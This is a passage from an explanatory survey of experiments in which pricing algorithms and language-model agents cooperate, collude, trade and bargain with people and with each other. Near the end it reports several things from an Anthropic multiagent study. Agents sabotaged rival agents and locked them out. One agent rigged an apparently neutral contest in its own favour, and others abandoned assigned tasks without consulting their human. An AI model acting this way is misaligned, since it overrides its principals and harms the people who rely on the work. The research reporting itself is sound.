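Algorithms can settle on such an odd strategy because they learn about each situation separately. If two algorithms keep defecting and each earn 25 a round, their estimated value of defecting after mutual defection may fall below their estimate for cooperating. If both then switch at about the same time, each earns 48, which reinforces cooperation after mutual defection but not in any other situation. With R at 48, 56% of the algorithms played win-shift lose-shift at a discount factor of 0.9 and 64% at 0.95. This explains why they cooperated less as they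 became more patient.

With more exploration, win-stay lose-shift became the most common strategy where the reward for cooperation was high. When R was 32, however, 92% of the most exploratory algorithms always defected, even at a discount factor of 0.95. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay lose-shift as an equilibrium in this version, but with R this low, its single round of punishment is too light to deter defection. Defecting once and then being punished for a round is worth 50 + 0.95 × 25 ≈ 74 points, while cooperating in both rounds is worth 32 + 0.95 × 32 ≈ 62.

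Grim trigger would deter defection here. When the algorithms changed partners during training, grim trigger became their main way of cooperating, and win-shift lose-shift disappeared. They still rarely learned tit-for-tat, so their mix of strategies remained different from people's.

### Mixed markets with two and three sellers

When the game is a market, cooperation between sellers means high prices, and algorithms can be better at it than people. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used the market with two or three sellers, 60 buyers and prices from 0 to 5. Werner ran 10 million training simulations for each number of sellers and looked for the algorithm a firm would want to use. It had to earn high profits, choose the best reply to its training partners in as many situations as possible, and be able to return to high prices after a disruption. The chosen algorithm stopped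 learning before it played against people.

The 313 participants played online in 2021, in three matches of 25, 17 and 11 rounds. They knew which sellers were algorithms but not how the algorithms worked. Each algorithm earned money for a participant who made no decisions, so undercutting it still took money from a person. The table shows the average market price, where the market price is the lowest price on offer.

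| Algorithms in the market | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm made no significant difference to the price (p = 0.84), but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level of 4. Longer exploration probably explains the apparent conflict with the finding that people cooperate more than algorithms. Werner's algorithms explored for far longer than those in the baseline prisoner's dilemma, and long exploration allowed algorithms to cooperate more than people in that game.

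In markets with three sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm appeared to lower the price, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.07, with only seven independent groups in each condition). Replacing a second person raised the price, and that change was clearly significant. The price was about the same with three algorithms as with two.

People got better at colluding with experience. Between the first match and the last, prices in all-human markets rose from 2.14 to 2.84 with two sellers and from 1.57 to 2.40 with three. Algorithms still charged more than experienced people in markets with two sellers, but no longer did in markets with three. Werner found the same pattern in an additional experiment with six matches.

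The price of 2.26 for three algorithms probably understates the risk to customers. It is an average across 1,000 training runs, many of which turned out badly for the sellers, whereas the mixed markets used only the selected algorithm. Three copies of that algorithm would charge 4 indefinitely. If all three firms chose their algorithm as carefully as Werner did, or bought it from the same supplier, customers could pay much more than 2.26.

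### Why a third seller weakens the rule

The selected algorithm plays the win-stay lose-shift rule from the earlier pricing example. It charges 4 only after a round in which all sellers in the market charged 4 or all charged 1. With two sellers, this deters undercutting if the discount factor is at least 2/3.

With three sellers, each one's share of the collusive profit is smaller, but a seller who undercuts still takes the whole market. At a shared price of 4 each earns 80, and at a price of 1 each earns 20. Undercutting would be unprofitable only if

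80 + 80δ ≥ 180 + 20δ, which means δ ≥ 5/3.

No discount factor can be that high. A person facing two of these algorithms therefore does best by charging 3 whenever they charge 4, waiting out one round at a price of 1, and then undercutting again.

Werner estimated how many people used each strategy in the last match. The earnings in the table follow from the market rules and cover two rounds, without discounting.

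| What the person charges | Earnings against one algorithm | Share of people | Earnings against two algorithms | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 240 | 61% | 160 | 48% |
| 3 when the algorithms charge 4, then 1 | 210 | 29% | 200 | 29% |
| 2 when the algorithms charge 4, then 1 | 150 | 0% | 140 | 2% |
| Always 1 | 90 | 10% | 80 | 22% |

The same share of people repeatedly undercut to 3 in both markets, although this lost them money in one and made them money in the other. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of around 10 percentage points for the common strategies, but many people clearly failed to find the most profitable reply. The average prices of 2.61 and 2.48 therefore combine markets where the price stayed at 4 with markets where it rose and fell in alternate rounds.

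The people who always charged 4 did not behave like the no-regret sellers in Collina and colleagues' theorems, because a fixed price of 3 would have earned them far more against the prices the algorithms actually charged. At least about half of the people joined the cartel instead of breaking it up.

Two people facing one algorithm have a harder problem. After any mismatch, both must charge 1 in the same round and then raise their prices to 4 at exactly the right moment, and they cannot talk to each other. A few groups managed this, but in most the price stayed close to 1.

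People seem to collude more easily with win-stay lose-shift because it is simple. All of the 100 best-scoring algorithms for two-seller markets had learned this rule, but only about a quarter of those for three-seller markets had. Others punished for longer, in more complicated ways. Werner ran an extra experiment in which one person faced two of these more complicated algorithms. Undercutting no longer paid, so charging 4 was the most profitable reply. Even so, prices were lower than with win-stay lose-shift, probably because people couldn't work out what the algorithms were doing.

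### A tit-for-tat seller

A different algorithm raised prices in a market of three sellers. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, gave each seller a choice of two prices, 100 and 60. If all three charge 100, each earns 800. If only one charges 60, that seller earns 1,440 and the others earn nothing. If all three charge 60, each earns 480.

The researchers wrote the algorithm themselves, as a version of tit-for-tat for several players. It charges the high price of 100 in the first round. After that, the probability that it charges 100 equals the share of its rivals who did so in the previous round. If one of its two rivals charged 100, for example, there is a 50% chance that it will charge 100 next.

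The 309 participants played three matches of 20 to 24 rounds. Some knew whether an algorithm was in their market, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance. The table gives the share of high prices in rounds 6 to 19 of the last match.

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of an algorithm | 22% | 51% |
| Whether there was an algorithm | 28% | 38% |

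Across all matches, the algorithm significantly increased the share of high prices when people were uncertain, but not when they knew. These shares include the algorithm's own choices, but the order of the four groups is the same if only human choices are counted.

The algorithm helped because it started or resumed cooperation more readily than people did. It always opened with the high price, while people did so less than half the time. When both its rivals charged the high price, it always charged the high price in the next round. People who had undercut two such rivals switched to the high price only 29% of the time. When one rival had charged the high price and the other the low price, the algorithm chose the high price half the time and people about a quarter of the time. People mostly repeated their own last choice, so a group that had fallen to the low price tended to stay there.

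However, the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals. All three firms benefited from the higher prices, but the algorithm kept setting high prices that its human rivals undercut, and it earned nothing in those rounds. Normann and Sternberg conclude that no firm would want to be the first to adopt the algorithm.

### Why the results differ

One algorithm among three sellers raised prices in Normann and Sternberg's experiment and lowered them in Werner's. These results conflict less than they seem to. Werner's participants all knew which seller was an algorithm, so the fair comparison is with the participants in Normann and Sternberg's experiment who also knew, and among them the increase was not significant. The decrease in Werner's experiment was itself only weakly significant.

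The temptation to undercut probably doesn't explain the remaining difference. If sellers punish undercutting by charging the low price forever, a cartel needs a discount factor of at least 640/960 ≈ 0.67 in Normann and Sternberg's market and 100/160 ≈ 0.63 in Werner's three-seller market, where the punishment price is 1. In both experiments, another round was likely enough to meet these conditions.

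The two rules respond very differently to partial cooperation. When only one of the two people charges the high price, proportional tit-for-tat charges it half the time, and if the other person switches to the high price, the algorithm follows immediately. Win-stay lose-shift instead keeps charging 1 until everyone else has also charged 1. This suits a partner who understands the rule, but two people trying to guess each other's moves can easily get stuck.

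The number of prices probably matters too. With two prices, everybody can see which one is cooperative, but with six, a seller who tries 3 as a compromise triggers the same punishment as one who charges 0. Werner attributes the result to the human sellers' strategies, which fits this explanation. But neither experiment varied the rule and the number of prices separately, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

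Normann and colleagues cite studies by Schauer and Schnurr and by Hunold and Werner as further evidence that algorithms can raise prices in markets with people. In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would use an algorithm.

### Knowing that a seller is a machine

Normann and Sternberg found no significant effect of telling people about the algorithm, whereas Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots lost their advantage when people knew they were playing bots. Werner relied on Normann and Sternberg's finding when deciding to tell all participants which sellers were algorithms.

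The null result is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless. With an algorithm in the market, the share of high prices in the last match was 38% when people knew about it and 51% when they were uncertain. This difference is in the same direction as the earlier study's result, although it could be due to chance. Normann and Sternberg also predicted how their four groups would rank, assuming that people are sceptical of machines. Average cooperation rates followed the predicted order, and a joint test of the ranking was significant.

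The contrast between the groups was also milder than in the earlier experiment, which misled some participants about their partner. Normann and Sternberg did not deceive anyone, so even their uncertain participants thought there might be a machine in the market. Because a participant received the algorithm's profits, people had more reason to feel that exploiting it harmed someone.

At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked the uncertain participants how likely it was that an algorithm had been present. The average guess was 58% in markets with three people and 46% in markets that contained an algorithm. The more often participants had seen sellers fail to match prices, the more likely they were to suspect an algorithm. They apparently took cooperation as a sign of a human partner. A sufficiently cooperative algorithm could therefore pass for a person without a human name or manner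 of speaking.

Messages might strengthen this effect. Werner cites work by Crandall and colleagues (2018), who designed algorithms to cooperate with people, as a sign that communication can help machines coordinate. Among people, communication greatly increases collusion. The sellers in Werner's and in Normann and Sternberg's markets could communicate only through their prices, so these experiments don't show how well people would collude with an algorithm that could explain its rule. In many of Werner's markets with a single algorithm, one message telling both people to charge 4 after a round at a price of 1 might have led to collusion.

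### When people decide whether to delegate

A firm can decline to use a pricing algorithm, or overrule it. Normann and colleagues studied this choice with 300 participants, using the two-seller market and the same win-stay lose-shift algorithm that Werner had used. A third of the participants set all their own prices. Another third could hand pricing over to the algorithm at the start of each of five matches, but could not take back control until the match ended. The rest could ask for the algorithm's recommendations and follow or ignore them.

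Everyone practised against the algorithm for 15 rounds. Those who could use it also saw how much firms had earned in the earlier experiment when neither firm, one firm or both firms used it, so they had good reason to know that the two firms would earn the most if both used it.

Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the match and on how much control they kept. Adoption was 29 percentage points higher for recommendations than for full delegation. It fell in both groups, by about 5 points per match under full delegation and more slowly for recommendations.

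In the first match, full delegation raised the average market price by 0.64 compared with the group without an algorithm. By the last match, the group without an algorithm had the highest average price, at 3.12, compared with 2.72 with full delegation and 2.22 with recommendations. Both differences from the group without an algorithm were significant. People without an algorithm had become better at colluding with practice, while those with access to a collusive algorithm had not.

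Full delegation works perfectly for the sellers if both choose it, but after the first match, both did so in only about a quarter of markets. In around half, one seller delegated and the other set prices by hand. Prices in these mixed markets were lower, although the seller who set prices by hand would have earned the most by charging 4 throughout.

Repeated undercutting costs the person only 30 over two rounds, but the seller who delegated earns 30 instead of 240. That seller has good reason to keep control next time, which may help explain why adoption fell.

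Prices were lowest in markets where both people had declined to delegate, even lower than in the group that never had the option. People who turn down a collusive algorithm may intend to undercut. Normann and colleagues note that refusing to adopt can be a way of departing from a cartel. Participants were also fairly good at guessing whether their rival had delegated. On average, they put the chance at 81% when the rival had delegated and 38% when the rival had not, so a seller who saw no sign of the algorithm may have expected competition.

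Recommendations failed for a different reason. Both sellers asked for them in 62% to 72% of markets, more than enough to keep average prices high if people had followed the advice. Instead, prices started high and dropped in the second round. Once one seller undercut the recommended price of 4, the algorithm advised both to charge 1 as a punishment. People tended to accept this advice, but they often didn't follow the later recommendation to go back to 4.

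## Language models in cooperation and coordination games

The pricing algorithms in these experiments could each play only one game, whereas a language model can play almost any game from a written description of the rules. When language models play each other, they often open much as people do, but they respond differently to what happens next. Copies of one model also vary far less than a group of people.

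### GPT-4 in repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all of which are now old. The models played 144 two-player, two-option games for ten rounds each. The prompt described the payoffs, listed the earlier rounds and asked for a one-letter answer, so the models could not reason in writing before they chose. The table gives each model's points as a share of the most it could have earned if its partner had also played to maximize that model's points.

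| Type of game | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players want the same outcome | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and its relatives | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| One player can always come out ahead | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| No pair of choices is stable | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Both want to match, but on different options | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Both do best by settling for their second choice | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

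These scores count only a model's own earnings, so a high score in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't mean the model cooperated. In the version that Akata and colleagues studied most closely, each player earned 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 10 and its partner nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, much like a grim-trigger player.

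One of GPT-4's partners was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 defected in every round after the first, earning 90 points and leaving the program with 10. If it had gone back to cooperating immediately, it would have earned 72 and the program 82. Standard theory also supports defecting throughout when both players know which round is the last. GPT-4 was just as unforgiving when the researchers changed the wording, the labels and the order of the options. When they mentioned that the other player might make mistakes, it began to cooperate again, as people do when told the same.

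GPT-4 did poorly in the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players score nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gave GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, and the other gave GPT-4 7 and its partner 10. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers programmed a partner that alternated between the options. GPT-4 always chose the option that gave it 10, so the two matched in only half the rounds. It averaged 5 points a round instead of the 8.5 it would have earned by taking turns, so its stubbornness, unlike its grudge, lowered its own score.

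When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round, or from the third if it was watching the game as an outsider. When they then had it predict its partner's move before each of its own choices, it started taking turns from the fifth round.

The researchers also recruited 195 people to play both games for ten rounds each. All of them played with GPT-4, either in its basic form or with the prediction step, but knew only that their partner could be a person or a machine. With the prediction step, pairs matched their choices more often in the battle of the sexes, and participants earned more. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also rose slightly, though participants' earnings there did not change significantly. Participants were more likely to think the version with the prediction step was human. Normann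 and Sternberg's participants had likewise associated cooperation with human partners.

Taking turns is difficult for people too. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone with a similar game, in which two players had to choose different options and one option paid more. Players took turns much more often when they could watch each other move towards an option than when they had to choose at the same moment. GPT-4 always had to choose without seeing its partner move, although taking turns should have been easy with a partner that alternated reliably.

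### What has changed in newer models

Language models do not typically play as unforgivingly and stubbornly as GPT-4 did. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 newer models from seven developers play 38 games with each other and with simple programs. The models' success rates in coordination games were fairly similar, between 62% and 85%, but their cooperation rates in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

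| | Overall | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Under 3% | Under 3% |

People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games, so none of these three models ends the game as people do. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and then always defected, like a player who cooperates only to protect a reputation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most last rounds, when its partner could no longer punish it for defecting. Affonso suggests that this model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have thought about the end of the game.

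Cooperation also changed sharply from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% to 57%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so even a single developer's current models can differ widely. A firm that upgrades an agent's underlying model would have to test the agent's behaviour again.

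Affonso compares these rates with an average of about 37% in human experiments, but those experiments lasted a single round. In the repeated games that Kasberger and colleagues studied, people cooperated from 8% to 89% of the time, depending on the payoffs and on how likely another round was. A better test of human-likeness is whether a model's cooperation rises and falls under the same conditions as people's.

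Copies of one model have an advantage when they need to choose the same action. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), agents played a single round without communicating, and each knew that its partner was a copy of itself, which is close to the situation in Hofstadter's argument for superrationality. In most types of two-player game, the commercially hosted models and several open-weight ones, which anyone can download, scored above the Nash equilibrium. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Open-weight models scored below the equilibrium in the battle of the sexes, and models generally did badly when they had to choose different actions. Most models also scored below the equilibrium in team games with three possible actions.

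In the battle of the sexes, having a copy as a partner can be a handicap. Two copies that always hold out for their favourite option never match, and neither do two that always give way. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, the game has an equilibrium in which each player picks its favourite with probability 10/17, and two such players match 48% of the time. Copies need something to tell them apart, such as a coin toss or a history of whose turn it is.

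### How a population of models settles on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a convention arises when many agents meet in pairs. They used the naming game, which researchers had already run with people. In the standard version, all 24 agents run on the same model:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
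2. Each agent sees ten letters in a random order, along with a record of its own last five interactions: what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it got.
3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program updates both records and picks the next pair.

The agents don't know that they belong to a group, and nothing rewards group-wide agreement. Yet populations of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a single letter. The Llama 2 populations took longest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from 26 letters.

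Agents almost always kept a letter that had just worked and switched to their partner's letter after a failure. In one test with two letters, Llama 3.1 kept its letter after a success 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. These habits are enough to produce a convention, because a letter that becomes slightly more common succeeds more often, so more agents keep it.

Agents can also seem to agree without negotiating because they share a preference for certain names. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found this in a similar naming game with open-weight models, where every agent at first saw the same list in the same order. When each agent got its own order, seven of eight models still formed conventions but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer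 did so reliably. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent at every step, so the order can't explain their results. Both studies face Barrie and Törnberg's objection that the models may have read about the human experiments and be reproducing the known outcome.

### A bias that the first choice doesn't reveal

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, though equally good letters should do so about equally often. The favoured letters differed between models. The agents' initial preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they nearly always started with A, and A became the convention. But some letters repeatedly became the convention even when the agents' first choices showed no preference.

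Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in Llama 3.1 using only two letters, Q and M. With no history, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. Choices were still balanced overall after one interaction, but by the third the agents favoured M because they treated the two letters differently after repeated failures.

When an agent chose M and met a partner who chose Q, then switched to Q and met a partner who chose M, it next chose M 85% of the time. With M and Q swapped, it next chose Q only 45% of the time. Without a bias, the two figures would be equal. Averaged over the eight likely histories, M's share was 56%, and these two histories accounted for almost four-fifths of the excess over 50%. The group then amplified this small lead, since agents who chose M succeeded more often and kept choosing it.

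Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge without any individual bias. That is true of an agent's first choice, but the lopsided response to failure is a property of each agent, and the researchers measured it by giving a single agent different histories. A safety test that asks a model one question at a time would miss this response, but one that also varied the model's history could find it.

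People in a group might have quirks like this too, but their quirks would differ from person to person and partly cancel out. All 24 copies had the same quirk, so nothing offset it.

### How a committed minority overturns a convention

To test how stable these conventions are, Ashery and colleagues started with a group that had already agreed on one of two letters, then added agents that always used the other. In a theoretical model of the naming game, such agents must make up between 10% and 40% of the group to convert everyone else. In an experiment with people, the share needed was about 25%.

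Among the language models, the critical share ranged from 2% for Llama 3, where one committed agent was enough in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2, where the committed agents had to be a majority. A letter that the group tended to favour was harder to dislodge. In Llama 3.1 groups, the agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure.

The Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions instead of five, so the extremes are not strictly comparable. But the range is wide enough that the human threshold of 25% is little help in predicting how a group of language models will behave. In a group as easily swayed as the Llama 3 agents, anyone who controlled one agent could change the convention for the whole group.

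### Asset markets with fewer bubbles

Human traders in laboratory markets often bid an asset up far beyond its value and then sell in a rush. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 rounds, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share was therefore worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout, since 14 units of cash earned the same 0.7 per round.

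Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model trading in each, and compared them with 19 human markets. The gaps in the table are the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors, and the human gap is for the average price across markets.

| Traders | Typical gap between price and value | Price pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to 14 |
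| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Below 14, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble and crash |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubbles |

Even the model with the largest gap stayed far closer to the true value than people did. A trader who pays 20 for a share worth 14 usually hopes that somebody else will pay 25. That hope is reasonable in a group that includes a few optimists, but not among 20 copies of the same model that have all calculated that the share is worth 14. The models' final earnings were also more alike than people's.

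Mixing the models did little to make the market behave like a human one. Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of the six models into one market and ran it three times. In two runs prices stayed near 14, and in the other a bubble formed, with a lower peak than in human markets. Conditions differed slightly for people and models, as people had only 20 seconds to place their orders and the models could keep written notes from round to round.

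### Slower trading where nobody knows the right price

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were less rational traders than people in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade takes place when one side accepts the other's price. In the asset market, by contrast, the models had seemed more rational than people. The study copied a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith, in which people came close to the theoretical price within a few rounds.

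The market had 11 buyers, each with a private maximum price, and 11 sellers, each with a private minimum. These limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. The traders would gain the most in total from six trades at about $2.00, but no trader knew enough to calculate that price. The table shows the fifth and last round. The models' results are averages over ten runs.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread around $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
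|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

Most agents improved on the best offer by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed, and many rounds reached the 300-turn limit first. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that the agents might have completed more trades with more time. The smallest of the three models was the most human-like, but the experiment was not designed to test the effect of size.

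In one market, a trader can calculate the value of 14 from the instructions by dividing 0.7 by 0.05, so a model that can do the division has an advantage over a person in a hurry. In the other, the price reaches $2.00 only if traders give up some profit to make a deal. People did this readily, while GPT-5.4 refused to give up even small amounts of profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro conceded more and accepted offers across an average gap of about $0.50, but its markets still produced fewer than six trades.

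### When the average looks human

A model can match the average result of a human experiment without behaving like the people in it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often people and models cooperated when they kept the same partner and when their partners changed.

| | Fixed partner | Changing partners | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
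| People | 56% | 29% | 42% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% | 39% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People cooperate less when their partners change because they can't expect a favour to be returned. Phi, a Microsoft model, comes within a few points of the human average but cooperates more when partners change. Gemma's cooperation fell, but only by 5 points, compared with 28 for people. GPT-3.5, an older model, was similarly unresponsive in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*. It cooperated about half the time, regardless of how many neighbours it had or how large the payoff from cooperating was.

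Bin Tareaf compared open-weight models with published human results in five kinds of game. In a public goods game, people typically start by contributing about half their money and then contribute less as the rounds go by. Eight of eleven models were close enough to people to pass a statistical test of equivalence in the first round, but none were in the last. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation fell within the human range. Small changes to the prompt could also have large effects. One model's cooperation dropped by 58 percentage points when the two actions appeared in the opposite order. All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may match people more closely.

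A matching average also doesn't show how much individuals differ. Suppose ten agents each send a job to one of two servers, and each server can handle six jobs. The jobs fit about 66% of the time if ten people choose independently and at random, but never if ten copies of one agent all choose the same server each time. In both cases, each server may still receive half the jobs over many days.

Real copies are somewhere in between. If each of n agents picks an option with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of the group's share is

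p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 100 independent agents and p = 0.5, the share making a given choice typically lands within about 5 percentage points of 50%. A correlation of 0.2 between agents widens this range to 23 points, about the same as for five independent people. Adding more copies barely narrows it, because their choices still tend to move together.

Developers can make a model's answers more random, which lowers the correlation but doesn't create different kinds of players. In Werner's two-seller market, most people always charged the high price, but some repeatedly undercut it and a few always charged 1. A group of copies that each chose among these prices at random could reproduce the average price, but none of them would consistently cooperate or undercut.

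### Thirty agents and one branch name

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of this uniformity in Claude agents. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a computer game together at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several gave their first story the same title. When agents were each free to build anything impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program, and they ran into similar failures.

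Uniformity does more harm when agents compete for something scarce. In an experiment with a shared queue for computing jobs, the agents had no other way to coordinate, and each flooded the queue to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also reports that stronger models can leave the group worse off when resources are limited.

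In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their earnings. In a mixed group of people, some would probably have kept cooperating and given the others a reason to resume, but when identical agents defect together, none are left cooperating. The tendency to choose the same strategy can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense, as it did in Anthropic's pricing game.

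Anthropic presents these cases as examples and did not compare them with human groups doing the same tasks. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all run on Claude. But agents may still react alike when they all face the same situation at once, such as a sudden fall in prices.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic also tested what copies of a model do when their instructions conflict. It told three agents to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. Only one version could be in use at a time, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models.

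With every model, the agents quickly began to treat one another's changes as deliberate obstruction and to interfere with one another's work. Claude Mythos 5 was the most successful model, and 98% of its runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. In some runs, agents gave up.

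Opus 4.6 was the model that cooperated most in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt laid out the payoffs and the other player's options. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents had to discover that there were other players and then realise that those players were following their own instructions. A high cooperation rate in a standard game evidently doesn't guarantee peaceful behaviour in a situation like this.

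More capable agents did not always make peace straight away, either. Some agents running on Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, won by force at first, then reversed what they had done and agreed to a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to decide.

In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves with a speed contest between their three versions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The two losing agents accepted the result and gave up the task they were assigned without asking the person who assigned it, but Anthropic's figures count this as a truce.

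## Experiments on bargaining between language-model agents

Two of Anthropic's three agents made peace by giving up their tasks. Bargaining agents face a similar temptation in every deal, because they can always reach agreement by giving away more of their owner's money. In experiments, most language-model agents reach sensible deals, but owners with weaker agents pay more and sell for less, apparently without noticing. Polite agents close more deals than cold ones, though often on slightly worse terms.

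### A surplus of 40

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a chair, and a buyer will pay at most 100. The difference, 40, is the surplus they have to divide. At a price of 70, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 30. At 80, each gains 20. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

Neither side knows the other's limit, so each has to guess it from the offers. This gives the first offer a strong pull. People tend to judge later offers against the first number they hear, even if it tells them little about what the item is worth, and they like to meet in the middle. If the seller opens at S, the buyer opens at B and they split the difference, then

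price = (S + B) / 2.

When the seller opens at 95 and the buyer at 65, they settle at 80. If the seller had opened at 109, they would have settled at 87. Each unit added to an opening offer raises the final price by half a unit, until the demand becomes so extreme that the other side gives up.

Language models don't seem to make opening offers quite as people do. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators. They bargained in conversation and with numbers alone, and in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adjusted smoothly to the situation and worked out what the other side wanted. The models anchored at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and kept aiming for fixed points, however strong their position was. In the chair example, they would anchor near 60 or 100, even when selling with three other buyers waiting.

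### Why people reject unfair splits

The ultimatum game reduces bargaining to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the players have 40 to divide, a responder who cared only about money would accept 1, so a proposer who expected this would offer 1. But in laboratory experiments, people typically offer 40% to 50% of the money and often refuse offers below 20%.

People refuse unfair offers because they resent them and will give up money to punish the proposer. Outside the laboratory, refusing can also be profitable, since someone known for refusing bad offers will receive better ones. Proposers understand the threat of refusal, and people give away less in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse.

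Refusals can make fairness the most profitable policy even for a selfish proposer. Suppose the smallest share that responders will accept varies evenly between 0 and 20. An offer of x, up to 20, then has a chance of x/20 of succeeding, and the proposer earns on average

(40 − x) × x/20.

Offering 5 earns the proposer 8.75, offering 10 earns 15, and offering 20 earns 20, the maximum. If the responder is instead an agent that accepts anything within its owner's limit, the proposer should offer 1. A bargaining agent therefore needs to be somewhat willing to walk away, as humans are, or to have a reputation for it. Otherwise, its owner will get very little from an opponent who knows how it behaves.

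### From trained bargainers to prompted ones

Lewis and colleagues' *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes early agents that learned to bargain in words. The agents trained on records of people dividing a few objects, then practised through self-play. Self-play made them tougher bargainers but made their language less human, because it rewarded points rather than sentences a person would understand. Cicero, a later agent that played Diplomacy, avoided this problem by writing its messages with a language model.

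By 2024, researchers could simply describe a negotiation to a general-purpose model. In NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games from that year, agents got better results by faking emotions such as desperation. The models in both studies are long outdated, but the result shows that an agent without feelings can still respond to an emotional appeal, presumably because people do so in the text it learned from.

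Newer models are stronger negotiators. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school negotiation cases with exact payoffs for each outcome, and compared more than 25,000 negotiations between agents with 167 human sessions at an elite business school. The best agents performed at the level of MBA students. However, an agent can reach that level without bargaining as a student would. The study also reports behavioural differences between models.

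### What a weaker agent costs

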